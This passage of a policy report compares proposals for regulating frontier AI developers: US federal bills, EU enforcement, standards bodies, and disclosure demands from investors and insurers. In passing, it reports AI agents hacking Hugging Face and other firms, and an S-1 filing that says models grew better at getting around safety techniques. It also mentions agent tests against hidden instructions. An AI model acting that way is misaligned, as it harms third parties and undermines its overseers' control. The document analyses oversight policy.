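The 180-day deadline looks optimistic. Congress told the EPA to write its greenhouse gas rule in December 2007, and the agency took 22 months, although engineers already knew how to measure fuel. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another federal proposal, describes a longer delay. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

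LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees when its sponsors introduced it on 23 July. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

### A regulator that does the checking itself

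*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a stricter system. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for safety frameworks and could not let safety margins fall below the level it had already set. Every framework would have to cover harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and loss of control. That scope makes the plan closer to the EU's code than the state laws are.

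ARI thinks there is no healthy market for private verifiers yet, so it would introduce them in phases. At first, government examiners would do all the checking. Once the regulator certified that enough accredited verifiers existed for a given risk, each developer would be checked by both government examiners and a verifier it chose. Later, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. A marked difference between the two examinations would trigger a review.

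ARI proposes that developers pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers, much as in the Gujarat experiment. ARI would also rotate verifiers and cap the share of income that any of them could earn from one developer. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits after a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. ARI would allow some protection while the government was still checking the same risk, then reduce it as the public came to depend on the verifiers' work. ARI's position is more persuasive, because verifiers have less reason to be careful if they have little to fear from doing a poor examination. The bill would let the government revoke a verifier's licence, but the harm might already have happened by then.

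The most original part of the plan covers AI that does AI research. It would give Washington a closer view of AI's role in developing new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Developers would mainly report the share of computing power that goes to autonomous research and the share of the AI's output that a person examines. They would file these figures every quarter and within four business days of any major change, a system ARI modelled on listed companies' SEC filings.

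Suppose Tern's autonomous share rises from 20% to 60% in a year while the share that people examine falls from 50% to 5%. A regulator could see that human oversight was shrinking without learning what the research was about. Both figures are percentages, so they don't need a common unit, which AI usually lacks, but developers would need to define "autonomous" the same way. An agent that works alone for a day and then asks one question could be counted as autonomous or not. A person could also "examine" an output by glancing at it, which is why ARI wants filings to describe whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge.

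The filings would be confidential, except for public summaries on safety and oversight and an aggregate government report. The plan's main weakness is that it needs skilled examiners from the first day, and the government would be competing to hire them with the companies it would examine.

### Pre-emption after the November elections

ARI proposes that complying with a federal rule should satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. States could still demand more. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would instead bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. The word "new" makes it somewhat unclear whether the bar applies to existing laws, but Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. State attorneys general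 could still choose to receive the federal reports and enforce the federal rules.

The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by the same sponsors, covered everything from AI literacy to international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but recommended against passing it. It thought a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

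Supporters of pre-emption want to avoid fifty sets of rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Congressman Scott Peters praises the bill for setting clear and uniform standards. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". For frontier safety, the burden of differing state laws is still small because the three laws share a template, but it would grow if states began to require different tests.

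The history of the SEC's climate rule is the best argument against broad pre-emption. When the SEC abandoned its rule, California's emissions law still applied. If Congress had pre-empted that law in 2024, a change of administration could have left large American companies with no general duty to report their emissions. As a compromise, pre-emption could start only once the federal minimum requirements are in force, and end if the government suspends them.

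Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. An override takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so the most likely bargain is probably stronger federal duties in exchange for some pre-emption of state laws.

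### What signing the EU's code does

Signing the Code of Practice gives a developer an agreed way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, but the Code's status under the act is somewhat weaker than CSET described. The act reserves a formal presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, and developers can rely on the Code only until such a standard appears. Signing still has practical benefits, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, while developers that don't sign, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information.

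A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request, usually by the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. A harmonised standard for frontier models would replace the Code for those duties and give developers more legal certainty. Drafting would also move from independent experts, who finished the Code in under a year, to standards bodies, which work more slowly and where large companies can afford to send more people to meetings.

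No harmonised standard for frontier models seems to exist yet. CEN and CENELEC have been working mainly on standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, and those standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the legal duties themselves, partly because the standards weren't ready.

### The Commission's first cases

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. A developer with yearly turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

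OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first to face these powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open formal investigations as early as December, after the companies' agents hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. The Commission was still assessing the companies' answers to its questions on 6 December.

Whether the AI Act applies is in dispute. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers tests like these. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face breach was already public, so the exemption may fit it less well. If the exemption applies, EU reports could leave out the activity that led to the breach, even though the Code covers a developer's own use of its models. Drafters elsewhere could learn from a published decision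 how far a reporting duty like this can reach, but they would learn little from a confidential settlement.

### Could other countries copy the Code?

Developers that sell in Europe have a reason to write their safety frameworks around the Code and use them everywhere. METR has already based its example framework mainly on the Code. Smith and colleagues think the new Congress could also bring the US closer to Europe. But no government outside the EU seems to have copied the Code into its own law.

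If other governments copied the EU's Code of Practice, developers' reports would be more likely to share headings than measurements, because each developer still defines its own risk tiers. The most detailed reports also go to the EU's AI Office in confidence, so another government would have to persuade developers to send it those reports too. That might be difficult for a country with a small market.

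The ISSB's standards, which no single government controls, spread further than any others in carbon reporting. This was partly because each country could adapt them and decide when to make them compulsory. The EU cut back its own, more ambitious sustainability rules, and it could do the same to the Code if Europe started to worry about its competitiveness in AI. Countries that had copied the Code would then have to decide whether to follow the cuts.

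### The slow route through ISO

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, write AI standards through a joint committee in which national bodies vote on successive drafts. A standard usually takes about three years. Their existing standards contain almost nothing specific to frontier risk:

| Standard | Subject | Does it set tests or thresholds for dangerous capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | managing any kind of risk | no |
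| ISO/IEC 23894 | managing risk from AI | no |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | how an organisation runs its AI work | no |

A company can get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, as Anthropic did in January 2025. The certificate shows that an auditor found the required management processes in place. Tern could get one regardless of how its internal model scored on a virology test.

These standards do include requirements that developers' frameworks often lack. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* notes that they separate the managers who handle a risk from the people who oversee those managers, and that they require adequate resources. The frameworks cover things the ISO risk standards neglect, such as incident reporting and stress-testing of models by outsiders. A useful international standard would combine the two and leave the tests to a separate list that another body could update more often, because the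 IEC can take up to twelve years to review a standard.

ISO closely copied the GHG Protocol, which suggests that ISO is better at endorsing a tested text than at writing a new one. Its endorsement would still be valuable because world trade rules encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards. CEN and CENELEC can also adopt ISO and IEC texts as European standards, which the Commission could then harmonise. ISO's members include the national standards bodies of the US and China, so Chinese developers would have a part in drafting the standard.

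The OECD could move faster because it doesn't write standards that companies certify against. It already runs the G7's questionnaire and has published a common format for reporting AI incidents. It could replace some of the questionnaire's open questions with fixed ones, such as what a model's refusal rate is on a named test. But the OECD can't penalise a developer that doesn't answer, and China isn't a member.

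### What a law can point to

California's SB 253 and the ISSB's climate standard could both require the GHG Protocol because companies had been using it for about twenty years. Where lawmakers had no suitable standard to require, the results depended on who chose the methods. The EPA had the staff and legal authority to prescribe them itself, but France gave companies too little guidance, and their reports were hard to compare.

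AI laws leave room for a common standard, but none yet fills that role. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar clause. A regulator could start with a narrow text that already exists, such as STREAM for biological and chemical tests, and add others as they mature. It should also keep the power to update the edition it cites. Otherwise it could get stuck with an outdated text, as the ISSB might with the 2004 GHG Protocol.

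Early evidence should be available in 2027, once the New York and Illinois laws are in force. Encouraging signs would include the three states agreeing on one incident form, California designating a federal reporting rule, or the Commission accepting an audit that a developer had commissioned for Illinois. A stronger sign would be two laws citing the same edition of the same standard, because reports under both laws would then use the same methods.

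Different definitions would matter more than different deadlines or fines, because a developer can meet the earliest deadline everywhere. If California widened its definition of an incident after the Hugging Face breach and New York didn't, their yearly totals would no longer count the same events. The most lasting split would come from each government approving its own tests. The same Tern model could then pass in California and fail in the EU, and both regulators would have staff, contracts and years of past results tied to their own tests.

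## Getting to a common standard through investors, insurers and customers

Before any law required it, many companies reported their emissions because CDP asked them to on behalf of investors. Investors, insurers and large customers could put similar pressure on frontier developers. So far these groups mostly ask different questions, and few of those questions concern severe risks to the public.

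### Adding AI to existing company reports

Partnership on AI published its draft recommendations in July 2026 to help companies cover AI in the reports they already write. The draft borrows the four headings that the TCFD created and the ISSB kept:

- Under governance, a company might explain what its board knows about AI and whether executives answer for failures.
- Under strategy, it might give the share of revenue that comes from high-risk uses and explain who is liable if one goes wrong.
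- Under risk management, which the draft widens to include impacts and opportunities, it might describe which problems have to reach the board.
- Under metrics and targets, it might report incidents and audit results.

Under the recommendations, companies choose their own metrics, because Partnership on AI thinks many AI risks don't suit numerical measurement. Tern could count only the incidents that customers complained about while a rival counted every blocked attack, and both would be complying.

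The draft isn't a new standard, so it uses the definitions of materiality in the rules that already apply to each company. Under those rules, companies should leave out anything immaterial, so whether a company reports a risk depends on which kind of materiality it has to use.

### A risk that hardly touches the accounts

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses Tern's released model to start an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. Investigators would have a 1% chance of proving the model helped. If they did prove it, the claims would wipe out Tern, which is worth $20 billion and makes $1 billion a year in profit.

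The expected cost to Tern's owners is 0.001 × 0.01 × $20 billion, or $200,000 a year, which is 0.02% of profit. The expected number of deaths among the public is 0.001 × 100,000, or 100 a year.

| Standard | Kind of materiality | Would Tern have to report this risk? |
|---|---|---|
| ISSB | financial | probably not |
| Global Reporting Initiative | impact | yes |
| EU's ESRS | either is enough | yes |

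Under financial materiality, Tern could probably omit the outbreak risk or cover it with a general warning. A cautious lawyer would add the warning, since US courts consider the size of a potential loss as well as its likelihood. Impact materiality depends on how many people a harm affects, how serious it is and whether it can be remedied, so Tern would have to report the risk. But none of the three standards has a topic for AI, according to Partnership on AI, so Tern would still decide for itself what to say about the risk.

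Partnership on AI argues that the two kinds of materiality are connected, because a company's profits ultimately depend on its relations with society. Here the connection is weak because the outbreak would be so hard to trace. If investigators had a 50% chance of proving Tern's role, the expected cost to its owners would rise to $10 million a year. Better tracing and stricter liability would give investors more reason to ask about the risk.

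### Anthropic's filing

US securities law bases disclosure on financial materiality, but it can still bring out a lot of information about public risks. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the form a company submits before it first sells shares to the public. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of the filing's 335 pages covered risks. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public.

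Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). These are serious admissions, but they are not measurements, so an investor could not use them to tell whether Anthropic's models are more dangerous than OpenAI's.

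Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing treats harms as possible costs to Anthropic and leaves out the harm its products could do to others. Chakravorti wants the company to also publish a "Public Risk Statement", and runs a register of AI harms that could supply its contents. Anthropic has an unusual reason to agree because, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). However, Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce that duty.

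The most informative part of the filing changed twice in two weeks. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the three versions:

| Version | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | this had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
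| 10 November | it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

Zinner found no separate announcement of the November decision, so the public seems to have learned of it from a document written for investors. The law probably encouraged that disclosure, because investors can sue over a misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to mislead them. US courts have also held that it can be misleading to call a risk hypothetical when it has already happened.

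Securities law made Anthropic update its conclusion, but the evidence stayed private. The filing doesn't identify the future models or include how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, so readers can't use it to check the decision. METR saw some of the company's forecasts, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing them.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

Most large companies disclose far less about AI than Anthropic does. Saeri and colleagues studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They searched 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, for the 24 AI risks on their list. A language model did the first pass, and people checked every classification. The researchers counted each company in the random group nine times to estimate results for the top 1,000.

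Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the top 1,000 was 62%, plus or minus about eight percentage points.

| Risk | Top 100 acknowledging it | Top 1,000 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Racing at the expense of safety | 0% | 0.9% |
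| Concentration of power | 0% | 0% |

An earlier survey asked 272 experts how severe each risk was likely to be. Their ratings had no clear relationship with how many companies acknowledged each risk. The experts rated dangerous capabilities, racing and concentration of power among the most severe risks, but companies hardly mentioned them.

Some of these low figures are reasonable, since a food company has little to say about misalignment. But most developers of general-purpose AI in the sample didn't acknowledge it either. The study measured only what companies say, so a company could manage a risk well without mentioning it. Readers would struggle to tell whether it did, because 71 of the top 100 described precautions but rarely linked one to a particular risk.

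Some investors want more disclosure. In 2024, shareholder proposals asking Apple and Netflix to report on their use of AI and their ethical guidelines for it won about 37% and 43% of the vote. An advisory committee to the SEC has called companies' AI risk disclosures "uneven and inconsistent", as Saeri and colleagues note. But these requests mostly concern how ordinary companies use AI. No investor group seems to ask every frontier developer the same questions about severe risks, the way CDP asks companies about emissions. Large investors in a private developer can also ask for information confidentially, which doesn't make public reports comparable.

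### What insurers ask for

Insurers and business customers read different documents from investors. Partnership on AI gives its own view of who uses what:

| Document | Investors | Insurers | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | main readers | main readers | some use them |
| Model reports | often use them | main readers | main readers |
| Incident reports | some use them | main readers | main readers |

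On this view, insurers have the broadest interest in a common standard. They also have a practical reason to want audits. In an earlier example, the estimated yearly chance of a disaster ranged from one in 27,000 to one in 37. For a policy that pays out $100 million, the expected loss would be between about $3,700 and $2.7 million a year. An insurer can't set a sensible price with a range that wide, and a good audit might narrow it.

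So far, many insurers have responded by limiting what they cover. In late 2025 several large US insurers sought permission to offer business policies that exclude AI losses. An exclusion signals an insurer's concern but doesn't give the company a standard to meet. Other insurers make cover depend on an assessment. Munich Re, for example, has insured the performance of some AI systems since 2018 and examines each system first. These assessments create demand for evidence, but mainly about whether a product works as promised, and insurers don't share one method.

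According to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig), Anthropic told investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) also reports that insuring the company's directors and officers is becoming more expensive. Higher prices show that insurers have noticed the risk, but they are not evidence that any insurer requires a safety audit.

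An insurer's financial interest in a catastrophe is limited by the size of its policy. An insurer with a $100 million policy pays the same amount whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has good reason to ask about common and moderate harms but much less reason to ask what separates a bad disaster from an extreme one. A law could change this by requiring developers to carry far more insurance. The US does this for nuclear power plants, and the plants' insurers inspect them.

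### What large buyers ask for

Business customers already ask software suppliers for independent security reports, and some customers now ask about AI too. The clearest example is the US government, where the White House budget office told agencies in a December 2025 memo to obtain a model or system card, or similar documentation, when they buy large language models. But the memo was mainly about political neutrality, so an agency could follow it without learning whether a model helps people build weapons.

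Large buyers sometimes want fewer safeguards. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan writes that the Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk, and that the two sides are still in court. Other developers could conclude that a large customer may punish them for keeping restrictions.

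Some buyers prefer a promise of compensation to a report. Sellers notes that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, promises to cover another party's losses without limit. A customer with such a promise has less reason to study the system card, but the people harmed in an outbreak would have no such contract.

AIUC wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, to answer buyers' questions with a certificate that lasts a year. The standard covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The society area includes precautions against agents helping with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Testers try to make an agent leak customers' data, follow instructions hidden in a document, invent facts or misuse its tools. Auditors check matters such as who is responsible when the agent fails.

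Some evidence suggests that a certificate can help a company get insurance. In early 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced insurance for its agents based on AIUC-1 testing. But AIUC also arranges insurance, so it profits if companies believe they need the certificate. A seller's announcement shows that the product exists, but better evidence would be a buyer that rejected an uncertified agent, or an insurer unconnected to AIUC that charged certified companies less. Even then, the certificate would apply to one product and not to its developer.

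### Speed or candour?

Even well-informed investors might not want what the public wants. If they expect the fastest developer to win most of the market, they may reward a company for releasing early and admitting little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing in this light. On that reading, the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, it expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails, and it would slow down only if the whole industry did. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports a warning that extra safety testing could affect Anthropic's competitive position.

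Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, or about 13% a month. If extra testing delayed all of that growth by a month, revenue would run about 12% below plan, a shortfall of roughly $650 million a month. California's maximum fine is far smaller, at $1 million per violation.

Candour has its own costs. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

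The usual reply is that hiding a risk costs a company more than disclosing it. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance didn't fully cover, shows that lawsuits can be expensive even for a very rich company. After a developer lists its shares, investors can also sue if a misleading safety report inflates the share price. Anthropic also markets itself to businesses partly on its reputation for safety, so it has more to lose from a concealed problem than a company that doesn't.

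Liability works best when victims can identify who harmed them and the company can afford to pay. Authors could show that Anthropic had copied their books, but the victims of Tern's outbreak would probably never learn that a model was involved. Even if they did, Tern could lose no more than its $20 billion. Fear of lawsuits can also make companies write vaguely. Liability probably does more to make developers' disclosures accurate than to broaden what they cover.

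Reputation may give developers a better reason to want a common standard. According to Ortutay, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and regulation on the whole industry. If so, each company has reason to care how candid its rivals are, and a shared standard would let it demand that they disclose the same things it does.

### When demand is strong enough

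Pressure from investors, insurers and customers could establish a common standard once developers lose money by not following it. Shops that accept payment cards have faced similar pressure since the mid-2000s, when the card networks agreed on one security standard. A shop that ignores it can face higher fees or lose the right to take cards. The networks could impose the standard because shops had few alternatives.

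Amazon, Google and Microsoft might be able to do something similar for AI, because many businesses buy frontier models through their cloud services. They could refuse to offer a model without an audited report. But all three have invested in frontier developers and build their own models, so they would be setting conditions for their own products and for companies whose success they profit from.

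Longer risk sections in securities filings and rising sales of certificates would be weak evidence of demand for a common standard. Stronger evidence would be several insurers publishing lower prices for developers audited against the same edition of a standard, or large buyers writing that edition into their contracts. Investors could send every frontier developer the same questions and publish the answers, including any refusals. The best test would come if the developer with the most capable model on the market refused to report. The standard would still be optional if that developer kept its customers, insurers and investors.
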